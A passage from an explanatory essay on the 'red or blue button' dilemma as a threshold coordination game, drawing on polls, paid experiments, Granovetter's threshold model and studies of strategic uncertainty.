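4. Ethical citizens get some satisfaction from doing their part under the best rule, and they do it if the satisfaction outweighs the cost.

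People can do their part by staying home if voting would be a greater burden than the rule requires them to bear. The model predicts that turnout will be high, and that the smaller side will vote at a higher rate but still lose more often than not.

Feddersen and Sandroni also identify a problem with Harsanyi's account of elections. If everyone agreed on the better candidate, one vote would elect her, so rule utilitarians should tell everyone else to stay at home. The button poll doesn't have this problem, because people who press blue lose nothing when blue wins, and extra blue presses protect against mistakes.

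Their approach, which takes other people's behaviour as given, suits the poll better than assuming that everyone obeys. Suppose a share e of the world will follow whichever rule is best, and 20% of everyone else will press blue regardless. A blue rule succeeds if e + 0.2(1 − e) is more than one half, so e must be above 37.5%.

If 40% of the world follows the rule, a blue rule brings blue to 52% and everyone lives, whereas a red rule leaves 12% dead. If only 30% follow it, a blue rule leaves 44% dead and a red rule 14%, so the rule-followers should press red. The choice of rule makes no difference if the others supply a blue majority by themselves, or if everyone else presses red and the rule-followers are a majority. In the second case, a blue rule would produce a majority, but no one else would have pressed blue and needed rescuing.

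The rule-followers don't know exactly how many of them there are, so they face the same problem as the adviser. If 12% of people die under a red rule and 48% die under a failed blue rule, the blue rule needs a chance of success above 75% to give fewer expected deaths.

They could also choose a rule that treats people differently, as Feddersen and Sandroni's voters do. If they expected a comfortable blue majority, the best rule might tell most people to press blue but excuse the parents of young children, because their deaths would do the most harm to others. Under this rule, a parent who pressed red would still be doing her part.

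## What do people choose when they are asked or paid?

Most people who answer the button question say they would press blue. The table shows results from three online polls that Know Your Meme describes and from two versions of the question that YouGov asked American adults between 1 and 5 May 2026.

| Poll | Answers | Joint action | Safe action | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, April 2023 | about 3,700 | 70% | 30% | – |
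| X, pills, August 2023 | 68,774 | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
| X, Tim Urban, April 2026 | over 95,500 | 57.9% | 42.1% | – |
| YouGov, blue and red | 562 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| YouGov, yellow and purple | 550 | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The Reddit row leaves out about 300 people who only wanted to see the results. The YouTube star MrBeast posted a near copy of Urban's poll on 28 April 2026. Blue won again, and Pirate Wires' *which button would you press* (2026) reports that the result was almost the same as Urban's.

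Even 95,500 votes on X are poor evidence of how the world would vote, because they come from people who happened to see the poll and chose to answer. A different audience can reverse the result. In *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* (2023), a thread on the forum The Motte, the user who brought up the pill poll also reported that red won a vote on another site by 90 to 10.

The polls were also worded differently. The Reddit poll, where blue did best, said a red majority would kill everyone who pressed blue, while Urban's mentioned only who would survive. But the two polls also reached different people three years apart, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point difference comes from the wording.

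### Changing the colors

One commenter in the *Culture War Roundup* thread bet that nearly the whole result came from people confusing the pills with the colors of the American parties, blue for Democrats and red for Republicans. YouGov tested this by randomly splitting 1,112 people into two halves and showing one half yellow and purple buttons instead. The joint action got 64% when it was blue and 62% when it was yellow. YouGov's margin of error is 3.9 points for the full sample, or nearly 8 points for a comparison between the halves, so the 2-point difference could be due to chance. Blue would also have won if everyone who wasn't sure had pressed red.

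The colors may still have mattered to some people. Among Republicans, 49% chose the joint action when it was blue and 63% when it was yellow. Perhaps some of them didn't want to press the Democrats' color. But there were only 155 Republicans in one half and 164 in the other, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 14 points. The share choosing the safe action was also similar, at 32% when it was red and 29% when it was purple. Most of the change was in the share who weren't sure, which was 18% with red and blue and 8% with purple and yellow.

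Independents moved 14 points in the opposite direction, from 66% for blue to 52% for yellow, and party loyalty can't easily explain that. The best evidence for a party effect is that people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 were 25 points more likely than Donald Trump's voters to choose the joint action when it was blue, but only 6 points more likely when it was yellow. Chance would rarely produce so large a change in a single comparison, but YouGov's tables allow dozens, and a few will look striking by luck.

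The same tables could mislead readers about what kind of person presses blue. Among college graduates, 74% chose blue, compared with 58% of people without a degree, but 19% of each group chose red. The whole difference comes from more people without a degree being unsure. With yellow and purple, the gap between the two groups shrank to 3 percentage points. Women chose blue more often than men by 9 points, but yellow by only 2.

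### Playing for money

Nobody in these polls had anything to lose, but Konovalov and colleagues (working paper, March 2025) had people play the game for cash. In June and July 2024 they recruited 98 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and put them in 14 anonymous groups of seven. Each player chose between a circle and a triangle. One shape was the safe action and the other was the joint action, which needed four of the seven players. After each round, players saw their own earnings and how many people had chosen each shape, but not who had chosen which. Each group played ten rounds together, and players kept their earnings from every round. They earned £12.44 on average, including a fixed £2, for about ten minutes' work.

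The groups played one of three versions.

| | Basic | Milder failure | Doubled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action, or joint success, pays | £1 | £1 | £2 |
| Failed joint action pays | nothing | 50p | nothing |
| People (groups) | 42 (6) | 42 (6) | 14 (2) |
| Joined in round 1 | 71% | 64% | 71% |
| Joined over all ten rounds | 70% | 59% | 44% |
| Rounds in which a group reached the threshold | 90% | 58% | 55% |

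The paper states that 90% of groups in the basic version cooperated in all ten rounds, but this is impossible with six groups, because five out of six is 83%. The figure must be a share of group-rounds. Six groups playing ten rounds make 60 group-rounds, and 54 of those is 90%. The other two figures also fit this reading, as 35 out of 60 and 11 out of 20. The paper's introduction puts the 90% next to the 62% of participants who cooperated, but the 62% covers all three versions. Across all three, groups reached the threshold in about 71% of group-rounds.

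Round 1 is the closest match to the button poll, because nobody had yet seen what the others would do. In that round, 68% of all players joined. If everyone had tossed a coin, a share that high would turn up about once in 5,000 experiments. So most people still choose the joint action when there is a small real cost, at least among those who sign up for online studies.

The differences between the versions are much less certain. Doubling the reward made no difference in round 1, so the fall to 44% happened entirely in later rounds, in two groups. If one group reached the threshold ten times and the other only in round 1, that would give the reported 55%. Konovalov and colleagues find that the 26-point gap between the basic and doubled versions is statistically significant, but when they separate the gap at the start from the trend over the rounds, neither is significant on its own. They find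 stronger significance for the group results, but their method is unreliable with so few groups.

Many players made the same choice in all ten rounds; 36% always joined and 18% never did. A player's last choice predicted her next one, but her last reward didn't. Some kept joining after their group had missed the threshold. In the basic version, players did not drift towards safety over the ten rounds, although Selten's trembling-hand argument might lead one to expect this as they noticed one another's lapses. Repetition also gives a selfish player no reason to join early to build trust, since staying safe in every round already earns the most money available.

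### The explanations the experimenters reject

Labels are the easiest explanation to dismiss. Konovalov and colleagues swapped the meanings of the circle and the triangle between groups and their positions on the screen between rounds, and found no preference for either shape. Fourteen groups are too few to detect a small label effect, but "circle" and "triangle" carry none of the associations of red and blue. The players were also choosing between sums of money, so no mention of living or dying prompted them to act nobly.

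Careless clicking can't produce the result either, because it pulls the share of joiners towards 50%. If a fifth of the players in the basic version clicked at random, the others must have joined 75% of the time for the total to reach 70%.

Quantal response theory assumes that people make mistakes but choose better-paying actions more often than worse ones. Joining never pays more than the safe option, so a selfish player who makes this kind of mistake should join at most half the time. The 68% joining rate in round 1 exceeds that limit, though the 44% rate in the doubled version doesn't.

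Level-k reasoning also implies that at most half the players should join if they are selfish. In that theory, level 0 players choose either option with equal probability, level 1 players choose the best reply to level 0, level 2 players choose the best reply to level 1, and so on. Selfish players at level 1 and above stay safe, so the expected share who join reaches half only if everyone is at level 0. However, a level 1 player who faces six level 0 players should join if her concern weight is above 0.37. The experiment is therefore evidence against shallow reasoning by selfish people, but people who care about others could have reasoned just as shallowly and joined.

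Attitudes to risk don't help to explain why players choose the joint action. For any sum of money, the safe action is at least as likely as the joint action to pay that much or more, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. Even a player who likes risk wants some chance of winning more in return for taking it, and the joint action offers none.

The bonus formula showed that over-optimism can't explain why a selfish player would join. Konovalov and colleagues add that disappointed optimists would have given up after a few rounds. This argument is weaker, because players in the basic version reached the threshold in nine rounds out of ten. Their optimism was accurate, so they had little to be disappointed about. Optimism could still have led players who cared about the others to join.

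Some players may have thought joint success paid more than the safe action, as it does in most games of this type, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. A player who joined in every round saw only what joining had earned her, so she could learn that the safe action paid just as well only by working it out from the rules. More than a third of the players always joined, and their choices don't show whether they understood this.

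### How much concern it takes

If the players did understand the rules, a little concern for others is enough to explain why they joined. Take the basic version, and suppose a player thinks each of the other six will independently join with a 70% chance, which is roughly how people behaved. Her calculation goes like this:

1. She loses her £1 if fewer than three of the others join. The chance of that is 7%, so joining costs her 7p on average.
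2. She is pivotal if exactly three of the others join, which has an 18.5% chance.
3. When she is pivotal, joining saves £1 for each of those three people. On average that is worth 56p to the others.
4. She should join if v × 56p is more than 7p, which means v must be above about 0.13.

So she should join if she would give up £1 for strangers to receive £8 in total. A small change in her belief about the others changes this requirement a lot.

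| Chance that each of the others joins | v must exceed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.34 |
| 40% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 60% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.03 |

The same pivotal-vote rule applies here, in a group small enough for pivotal votes to be common. The calculation takes the 70% from what people chose and doesn't use any statements about what they expected. Under a uniform belief, v would have to exceed 1, as in a group of any size. Mild concern could therefore have produced these choices if players expected most of the others to join.

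In their review of earlier research, Konovalov and colleagues suggest that a wish to raise the group's total earnings is unlikely to explain the result, because the total is highest when everyone chooses the safe option. But a player who expects most of the others to join doesn't expect that outcome, whatever they choose themselves. At a 70% belief, joining raises the expected total by 49p.

### Does the size of the reward matter?

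The calculation implies that the stakes shouldn't matter. Doubling the reward raises the 7p to 14p and the 56p to about £1.11, while paying 50p for failure halves the original amounts. The ratio stays the same in both versions, and so does the v that a player needs. But people joined less in both. A dislike of inequality doesn't explain the drop either, because a failed attempt leaves players' payoffs further apart when the reward is doubled and closer together when failure pays 50p.

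Konovalov and colleagues therefore adapt the model so that a player's concern for others needn't grow in proportion to the money at stake. This could explain the choices in the doubled version. If a player values her own second pound in full but the others' second pound less than their first, her risk grows faster than the good she thinks she does.

Their algebra for the milder version mistakenly leaves the player's own possible loss at £1, when it is now 50p. They therefore conclude that joining should fall as long as the player is happier when others earn more. But concern that is proportional to others' earnings meets that condition and predicts no change. With the loss corrected, diminishing concern can explain the milder version too. A failed attempt now leaves the others with 50p each, and raising them from 50p to £1 is worth less than half as much to her as raising them from nothing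 to £1.

Suppose the value she places on someone else's money grows with its square root. At a 70% belief, she needs a v of 0.13 to join in the basic version, 0.18 when the reward doubles and 0.22 when failure pays 50p. People would then join least when failure pays 50p, but in the experiment they joined least when the reward doubled. Doubling the reward made no difference in round 1, and only two groups played that version, so the stakes may have had no effect.

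### Blenders and life vests

In *You Should Press the Red Button, Never the Blue Button*, the journalist Robby Soave (2026) blames the blue majorities on wording that makes blue sound conscientious and red sound selfish. He suspects people would answer differently if the question said that red pressers live and blue pressers die unless 51% press blue. YouGov changed the colors, but that doesn't test his idea, because both halves of its respondents read that the joint action could save everyone.

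The *Culture War Roundup* thread includes a version by an X user called Roko, in which blue means walking into a room that is a human blender and red means doing nothing. If at least half of the people walk in, the blender overloads and they all live. In another version from the thread, the survivors of a plane crash are in the sea, each with a life vest. They can keep their vests or give them up to build a raft that will float only if more than half of them contribute.

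Many people who would press the blue button wouldn't walk into the blender, even though the payoffs are the same. A selfish player has no good reason to switch, since safety is at least as good under every wording. A player who cares about others can have a good reason, because she has to predict what they will do, and the blender may deter them even if they have no good reason to switch. Suppose her v is 0.5 and her uncertainty has the 10-point standard deviation used earlier. If she expects 60% of people to press a blue button, she needs a v above 0.13 and should press it. If she expects only 35% to walk into a blender, she needs a v above 1.44 and should stay out.

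In fact nobody needs to be put off by the blender itself. It is enough for everyone to suspect that other people will be.

If new wording changes a person's choice without changing her forecast of how others will vote, the change is a mistake. Suppose everyone in the world has read Urban's question, and a friend then describes it to one of them in terms of a blender. The friend has told her nothing about how the others will vote, so if she understood the original rules, she should press the same button as before. Soave's rewording might still help a reader who hadn't noticed that everyone also survives if everyone presses red, but it isn't evidence that people who read the usual wording will press red.

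Some rewordings also change the facts. According to Pirate Wires, Urban clarified that even toddlers would have to choose, alone and without help. With two buttons, many of them would press blue by accident. In the blender version, the safe action is to do nothing, so a baby who stays where she is survives. Far fewer people would join regardless of what others do, so there would be fewer people to rescue. This weakens the case for joining, even apart from the fear of a blender.

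A better test would copy YouGov's random split but give each half a different wording, and ask people what share of others they expect to join. If people's choices and forecasts changed together, the wording would probably be affecting choices by changing forecasts. If only their choices changed, the change would look more like a mistake.

Another commenter in the *Culture War Roundup* thread proposed a change to the game that could reveal more about motives. Each person chooses a pill for a random stranger, and another stranger chooses for her. A selfish player should choose blue, because it can't endanger her and might save her if someone has given her a blue pill. The commenter thought an altruist should choose red to protect the stranger, but, as Anna's case showed, that depends on how many people are likely to choose blue.

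### From small stakes to mortal ones

The obvious objection to the polls is that people risk nothing by pressing blue and feel generous for doing it. The user who started the discussion in the *Culture War Roundup* thread quoted a reply that called this "cost-free signaling" and predicted that red would win if voters believed the danger was real. Even in an anonymous poll, people may say they would do something admirable that they wouldn't actually do, because they want to think well of themselves.

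In two tests, the choice had real consequences. Pirate Wires reports that the writer Aella, who runs a small social network called Glosso, picked a tenth of its users at random and made them choose. If fewer than half chose blue, the accounts that did would be permanently banned. Blue won there too. But users of a small site run by someone who posts puzzles like this one are an unusual group, and losing an account is a nuisance that some of them might have found funny.

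The other test, an experiment by Konovalov and colleagues, closely resembles one that commenters in the thread suggested in 2023. They first suggested sharing the losing blue voters' money among the red voters. Someone pointed out that this would give red voters a reason to hope for a large blue minority, which the original poll doesn't. The improved version destroyed the money instead and gave red voters back exactly what they had put in.

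Players in the paid experiment risked only a prize they hadn't yet received, unlike people in the poll's scenario, who risk their lives. The experimenters made sure no one could lose her own money because earlier research on stag hunts had found that people cooperate more when losses are possible. If the same were true when people could die, more of them would choose blue. But that finding comes from games that reward successful cooperation, and someone afraid of dying can simply choose the safe option.

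Calculating from a player's concern for others gives no reason to expect her choice to change at higher stakes, because her own life and the lives she might save grow in value together. But someone who would happily risk 7p to give strangers 56p could still refuse a 7% chance of death to save 0.56 of a life on average. The experiment measures her concern about money, and she might care very little whether she or a stranger gets a pound while valuing her own life far more than the stranger's.

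Blue would have lost Urban's poll if about one in seven of its voters had switched to red. In YouGov's survey with red and blue buttons, more than one in five would have had to switch, even if everyone who wasn't sure had pressed red. Those shares are modest, considering how much a real threat of death differs from an idle question.

Besides fear, people's concern for their families might have changed. One person in the thread began by favoring red and then thought about her family. Her sister believes her own husband is color-blind, so she might press blue in case he did so by accident. He knows this, so he might press blue to protect her, and their mother would press it to protect them both. None of them could expect to save the others in a vote among billions, but people who were really afraid for their families might press blue anyway. There is also some evidence that people expect too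 little of strangers. Frankfurt School's *Homo cooperans* (2026) summarises a global study by Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk, who found that people systematically underestimate how willing others are to cooperate, although its participants weren't risking their lives either.

A player's choice in the real vote could depend on how far she discounts the polls. Suppose she starts from YouGov's 64% and thinks a quarter of those people would actually press red. She then expects a 48% blue share and, with a standard deviation of 10 points, should press blue if she values a stranger's life at more than 0.30 times her own. If she thinks half would press red, she expects a 32% blue share and should press blue only if she values a stranger's life at more than 2.4 times her own.

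## What happens when people weigh risk differently?

Two people can read the same rules, make the same forecast and still choose differently because one of them dislikes risk more. People can also differ in how much they care about others and in what they expect others to do, so a single choice doesn't show which of these differences produced it.

In the five-person game with a bonus of 1, joint success pays twice as much as safety. Suppose a player thinks each of the other four has a 50% chance of joining, so that joining succeeds 69% of the time. If she cares only about her average payoff, she joins, because 69% of 2 is more than the safe payoff of 1. If she dislikes risk enough to require a 71% chance of success, she stays safe. Giving the others' payoffs a concern weight of 0.03 would then be enough to make her join, if she values their money the way she values her own, because her vote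 might make joining succeed for two of them. If she thought each of the others had only a 30% chance of joining, the chance of success would drop to 35%, and she would stay safe even if she didn't mind risk.

### Personal cutoffs

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, u, which gives the value a person places on each payoff. To a risk-neutral person, £2 is worth twice as much as £1. To a risk-averse person, each extra pound is worth less than the one before. If her utility is the square root of the payoff, she would swap a 50% chance of £2 for any certain sum above 50p, even though that chance pays £1 on average.

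Let q again be the chance that the group reaches the threshold if she joins. A selfish player should join if

q × u(1 + g) + (1 − q) × u(0) > u(1).

Rearranging this gives her personal cutoff, the lowest chance of success at which she is willing to join:

[u(1) − u(0)] / [u(1 + g) − u(0)].

For a risk-neutral player, this equals 1/(1 + g), as in the earlier rule. The table also includes a risk-averse player, whose utility is the square root of the payoff, and a risk-loving player, whose utility is the square of the payoff.

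| Bonus g | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-loving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 91% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 89% | 80% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 67% | 44% |
| 1 | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 6% |

In the top row (the button poll), the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so a selfish person who likes risk has no more reason to press blue than a selfish person who avoids it. When there is something to gain, these two people can differ widely in how willing they are to choose the risky option.

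Risk attitude can matter in the poll for a player who cares about others, but it doesn't clearly favor red. Neither button is safe for her, because if she presses red and is pivotal, people she cares about die. In the five-person poll with the others tossing coins, the cutoff for v, the weight she puts on a stranger's life, was 0.42. The cutoff rises only to 0.46 if her utility is the square root of the sum of her own life and the strangers' lives weighted by v.

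### When people can see who has joined

A cautious person is easier to recruit once others have joined, because each new participant makes success more likely or punishment less likely. Her personal cutoff then becomes the number of people she must see join before she does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this idea to model riots, strikes and the spread of new products in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He calls this number her threshold, but "joining point" is clearer here because "threshold" already means the number of people the group needs to succeed.

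Granovetter imagines a hundred people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a joining point, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The joining points run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person at 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person at 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person at 2, and so on until all hundred have joined.

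If the person whose joining point is 1 is replaced by someone whose joining point is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average joining point rises from 49.50 to 49.51. In an uprising that needed fifty people, the original crowd would win, while the new one would leave one person to be arrested. Granovetter expects newspapers to describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the hundred people are the same.

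The general model has one equation. Let F(r) be the share of people whose joining point is at most r. If a share r has joined so far, the share who will have joined after the next step is

r(next) = F(r).

The process stops at a fixed point, where F(r) = r and exactly as many people are willing to take part as already do. Some fixed points are stable, so a few extra joiners attract nobody else. Others are tipping points, where too few people are willing to keep the process going just below the point, but each new group of joiners brings in a larger group just above it.

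Granovetter also tried joining points that follow a bell curve, keeping the average at 25% and changing only the spread. Anyone whose joining point falls below zero is an unconditional joint-chooser. These figures follow from his equation.

| Standard deviation | Share who end up joining |
|---|---|
| 5 points | Practically nobody |
| 12 points | About 4% |
| 13 points | Practically everyone |
| Extremely large | About half |

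The jump comes at about 12.2 points. At 12 points, the process stops at 4%, but the tipping point is just below 9%, so if 10% of the crowd joined at once, practically everyone else would follow. At 13 points, the process no longer stops at a low level, and the few unconditional joiners are enough to start a full cascade. The crowd in the top row fails because nobody will go first, even though nearly everyone in it would join if 40% of the others did.

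A group can also get stuck short of full participation. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) studies a network version of the game in which each person reacts only to her neighbours. If nobody refuses unconditionally, everyone joining is always an equilibrium, but there can be an enormous number of others with low or middling participation. People who simply respond to what their neighbours are doing now can settle in one of these.

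Friendships can change the outcome too. Granovetter describes someone who will join once half the crowd has, and who counts each friend as two strangers. If 48 out of 100 people have joined, including 15 of her 20 friends, she counts 63 out of 120, so she joins. But his simulations suggest that friendships stop a fragile cascade more readily than they start one. With friendships added, the crowd that had rioted in full most often ended with a single rioter, and the crowd that had stopped at one rioter rarely got above five or ten.

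### How often a random crowd gets going

The crowd with joining points from 0 to 99 is unlikely to form by chance. Granovetter considered random crowds of 100 drawn from a city whose whole population had this even spread. There is a 37% chance that a crowd contains nobody willing to start, and a 14% chance that it has one starter but nobody willing to be second. At most one person riots in about half of all crowds, so two cities with identical populations could have very different histories of unrest.

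Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, worked out the full range of outcomes for a group of N people with one guaranteed starter and everyone else's joining point drawn at random. The chance that exactly k people end up joining is

C(N − 1, k − 1) × Q × [1 − F(k/N)]^(N − k).

The first factor is the number of possible groups of recruits. Q is the chance that a given group can be recruited without a break, and the last factor is the chance that everyone outside the group holds out.

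Q is the difficult part. In *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026), Fontanari describes it as a condition on the recruits, ranked by willingness. The most willing must be prepared to join one person, the next to join two, and so on. Many fairly willing people aren't enough if none of them will join when only one person has.

When joining points are spread evenly, Q equals k^(k − 2)/N^(k − 1). In a full cascade k equals N, so the chance is exactly 1/N. A random crowd of 100 with a guaranteed starter therefore riots in full only 1% of the time, whereas Granovetter's 100, whose joining points are neatly arranged, always do. On average about 12 of the random 100 join. In a crowd of 10,000 the average is about 125, so the share falls from 12% to little more than 1%. This matches Fontanari's general result that the average share shrinks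 in proportion to 1/√N.

An even spread of joining points is a borderline case. Suppose the share of people willing to join once a share x has joined is x^α, where α = 1 is an even spread. In an extremely large population, if α is 0.9, the average joining point is 47% and one starter is enough to bring in practically everybody. If α is 1.1, the average is 52% and the starter recruits practically nobody. The change between these outcomes is more gradual in finite groups, but becomes sharper as the group grows. Fontanari also finds that if enough people are extremely reluctant, participation climbs smoothly and slowly from zero instead of jumping to 100%, even in an infinite population.

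### When nobody can see who has joined

Granovetter's model assumes that people see who has joined before they decide. In a secret vote they can't, so nobody waits for someone else to join first. Replacing a person whose joining point is 1 with one whose joining point is 2 therefore makes almost no difference. Each voter has to guess how other people's cutoffs are distributed, and how those people are guessing in turn.

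Those guesses can also produce tipping points. Consider two large groups playing a game with a bonus. In the first, everyone has a personal cutoff of 60%. In the second, half the people have a cutoff of 40% and half have one of 80%, so the average is also 60%. Suppose everyone in both groups estimates the same chance of success.

| Shared estimate | Share needed | First group (all 60%) | Second group (40% and 80%) |
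|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | Nobody joins | Half join and succeed |
| 65% | 60% | Everyone joins and succeeds | Half join and fail |

The groups are equally cautious on average, but each succeeds under conditions where the other fails. A rumor that raised everyone's estimate from 59% to 61% would take the first group from no participation to full participation, but it wouldn't change participation in the second.

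A player who isn't risk-averse may still choose the safe option because she expects others to. A risk-neutral player who could double her money should join if success is more likely than not, but she won't if she thinks most of the others are risk-averse and will stay out. If they are all risk-neutral but make the same mistake about each other, they all give up the bonus. Granovetter describes a similar problem in which women adopt family planning without telling their neighbours, so others who would have followed don't know that enough women have gone first.

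### Measuring caution about other people

Economists can measure how people feel about the risk in a dice roll by asking how much guaranteed money they would take instead. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, did the same for bets on what other people will do. In 2003 they recruited 174 people in Frankfurt and Barcelona, mostly business and economics students, and put them in anonymous groups of four, seven or ten.

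Each person made forty choices between a certain sum and an option that paid either €15 or nothing. In ten of them, a die roll gave the option a two-thirds chance of paying €15. In the other thirty, it paid €15 only if enough of the other group members also chose it, and the threshold was one third, two thirds or all of them, depending on the set of questions. Within each set, the certain sum rose from €1.50 to €15 in steps of €1.50. Nobody learned any results until the end, when the computer picked one of the forty choices and paid it out.

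The study also includes 86 people who answered the same questions on paper at a Mensa meeting in Cologne, for 40% of the payoffs. In all three cities, most people joined when the certain sum was low, then switched once to taking it as it rose. The table shows the highest certain sum that the average player turned down in the seven-person groups, with the Cologne sums scaled up to match.

| €15 depends on | Frankfurt | Cologne | Barcelona |
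|---|---|---|---|
| A die (two-thirds chance) | €7.50 | €8.50 | €9.10 |
| 3 of 7 joining | €8.60 | €12.10 | €11.10 |
| 5 of 7 joining | €6.20 | €9.80 | €9.90 |
| 7 of 7 joining | €4.40 | €7.60 | €8.70 |

The bet in the first row is worth €10 on average, so a risk-neutral person would turn down €9 but accept €10.50. In Frankfurt, 49% of players took the €9.

Players who were less willing to bet on a die were also less willing to rely on other players. In Frankfurt, a player who turned down €1.50 more in safe money to bet on the die turned down about 80 cents more to take the joint action, after allowing for age, gender and personality scores. The link was statistically significant in all three cities. Players who scored high on a scale of "experience seeking" also joined more often in Frankfurt, but not in the small Barcelona sample.

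The threshold turned a modest difference between two pools of players into a large difference between the groups drawn from them. When five of seven had to join and success paid double the certain €7.50, the paper puts the chance of success at 13% for a group drawn from the Frankfurt players and 83% for one drawn from Barcelona. Those figures imply that about 43% of individuals joined in Frankfurt and 79% in Barcelona. They are weak evidence of a difference between the two cities, because the Barcelona figures come from only 28 people, and in one of the two sessions there most players were unusually fond of risk.

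### The row with no bonus

In the last row of each list, the certain sum was €15, the same as the payoff for joint success. That choice has the same structure as the button poll, but with money at stake. Even with the easiest threshold, where a third of the others had to join, the paper's success rates imply that only about 15% of the Frankfurt players joined. Some of them may not have been paying attention, since seven people in Frankfurt also preferred the die to a certain €15.

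In the first round of the experiment by Konovalov and colleagues, 68% joined, compared with about one in six at €15 in the seven-person Frankfurt groups. The list probably explains much of the gap. A player who has watched the certain sum rise row by row can expect nearly everyone to have switched by the last row. A player who foresaw how few would join at €15 would need a concern weight of about 1.8 to justify joining, so even someone who valued the others' money as much as her own should have taken the €15. The players with circles and triangles had no such reason to expect failure. The contrast suggests that people's willingness to take the joint action for no extra reward depends heavily on how the choice is presented, and that the 68% may not carry over to other settings.

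### Caution or pessimism?

A player who takes €6 instead of betting on her group might dislike risk or might think the group will fail. In an earlier draft, Heinemann and colleagues used each person's choices about the die to estimate her attitude to risk, then worked out what chance of success would explain her choices in the group games. In Frankfurt, 46% of players were too pessimistic and 23% too optimistic when only a third of the others had to join. When everyone had to join, 14% were too pessimistic and 70% too optimistic.

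The likely reason is that people don't calculate the group's chances. Their choices fit a belief that the group is about as likely to succeed as any one person is to join. Suppose each of six other players has an 80% chance of joining. The chance that at least two join is 99.8%, and the chance that all six do is 26%. Someone who assumes 80% for both will be too cautious when two are needed and much too bold when all six are. People in larger groups also weren't significantly less willing to join, although unanimity was much less likely. When the safe option paid only €1.50, unanimity had a 37% chance in the Frankfurt groups of four and a 2% chance in the groups of ten.

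Most of them would have done better with the rule from global games, which assumes that every number of other joiners is equally likely. For seven players, the rule is to join if the certain sum is below €10.70 when three must join, €6.40 when five must and €2.10 when all seven must. Heinemann and colleagues calculate that, even allowing for players' dislike of risk, this rule would have worked better than their own choices for 78% of players in Frankfurt, 65% in Barcelona and 88% in Cologne.

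The theory behind the rule is less successful at explaining why people behave predictably. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared games with public and private information about the payoffs. Behaviour was about equally predictable in both, though only the private version has a single equilibrium. Public information also led to somewhat better results for the group.

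Uncertainty about other people's risk aversion might have the same effect as uncertainty about the payoffs. The economist Christian Hellwig showed in 2002 that it can lead to the same solution. This uncertainty is present even when everyone reads identical rules. In the journal version of the certainty-equivalent study, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) fit a model based on each kind of uncertainty to the choices, and both models describe them well.

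The method has a weakness because everyone in the group is weighing the same certain sum. Raising it from €6 to €7.50 makes the safe action more attractive to a player and also makes the others less likely to join, so her switching point isn't the price of a single fixed bet. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, avoided this problem by asking people what sum they would accept in place of playing a fixed two-person game, so that their answers didn't change the game. They compared those prices with prices for lotteries with known and unknown odds.

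In the stag hunt, most participants were pessimistic about getting the good outcome, but the typical participant neither liked nor disliked having her payoff depend on another person as such. In a second game, where players did best by choosing differently from each other, most were optimistic. These results make it hard to attribute reluctance to join to a general distaste for relying on strangers, and they suggest that pessimism plays a larger part. Good news about other players can correct pessimism, but it won't make anyone fonder of risk.

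### When some people have less to lose

So far everyone has faced the same payoffs, but payoffs often differ. After a failed uprising, reprisals may hit some neighbourhoods, including people there who stayed at home, and spare others. In *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2022) simulated such differences with 200 computer agents that learned from their own rewards.

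The agents played in random groups of six. Each could contribute a tenth of its money, and the group prevented a disaster if at least three did. Otherwise, each agent had its own chance of losing 70% of its remaining money. The game is closer to the villagers' bridge than to the button poll, because an agent that keeps its money is safe only if others contribute.

In the main comparison, the average chance of being hit was always 50%, but half the agents faced a higher risk and half a lower one. As the gap widened, fewer groups prevented the disaster. The steepest drop came when half the agents would certainly be hit and the other half were completely safe. Agents at high risk contributed more often than before, but not enough to make up for the lower contributions from those at low risk.

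The payoffs suggest why. A self-interested agent should pay only if its chance of being pivotal is high enough, and in this game the required chance is about 0.0875 divided by its risk. At a 50% risk that is 17.5%. Cutting the risk by 40 points from there affects willingness to pay much more than raising it by 40 points, because the requirement rises to about 88% in the first case but falls only to about 10% in the second. An agent with no risk should never pay.

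The simulated agents were simple learning programs, whereas people at low risk might contribute out of concern for their neighbours. Agents that wrongly believe they are in little danger behave like those that really are, so a group can fail because half its members mistakenly think the disaster won't affect them.

Granovetter's bell-curve crowd had plenty of people willing to follow and lacked only someone to start, so a wider spread of joining points helped by supplying a few who would. The groups of six needed half their members to pay, and they failed when a wider spread in how people weighed risk took away half the population's reason to pay.

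## What helps a group reach the threshold?

A group can miss its threshold even when every member would gain from reaching it. In a well-known experiment, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put 107 students into groups of 14 to 16. Each student picked a whole number from 1 to 7, and earned

60 cents + 20 cents × the lowest number in the group − 10 cents × her own number.

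Picking 7 was a joint action that needed the whole group. If everyone picked 7, each earned $1.30, but someone who picked 7 while anyone else picked 1 earned 10 cents. Picking 1 was a safe action, because it paid 70 cents whatever the others did.

In the first round, 31% picked 7 and 2% picked 1. But one cautious player could determine everyone's result, and people who had picked high numbers moved to lower ones. By the tenth round, 72% picked 1. When the experimenters had students play in fixed pairs instead, most pairs settled on 7.

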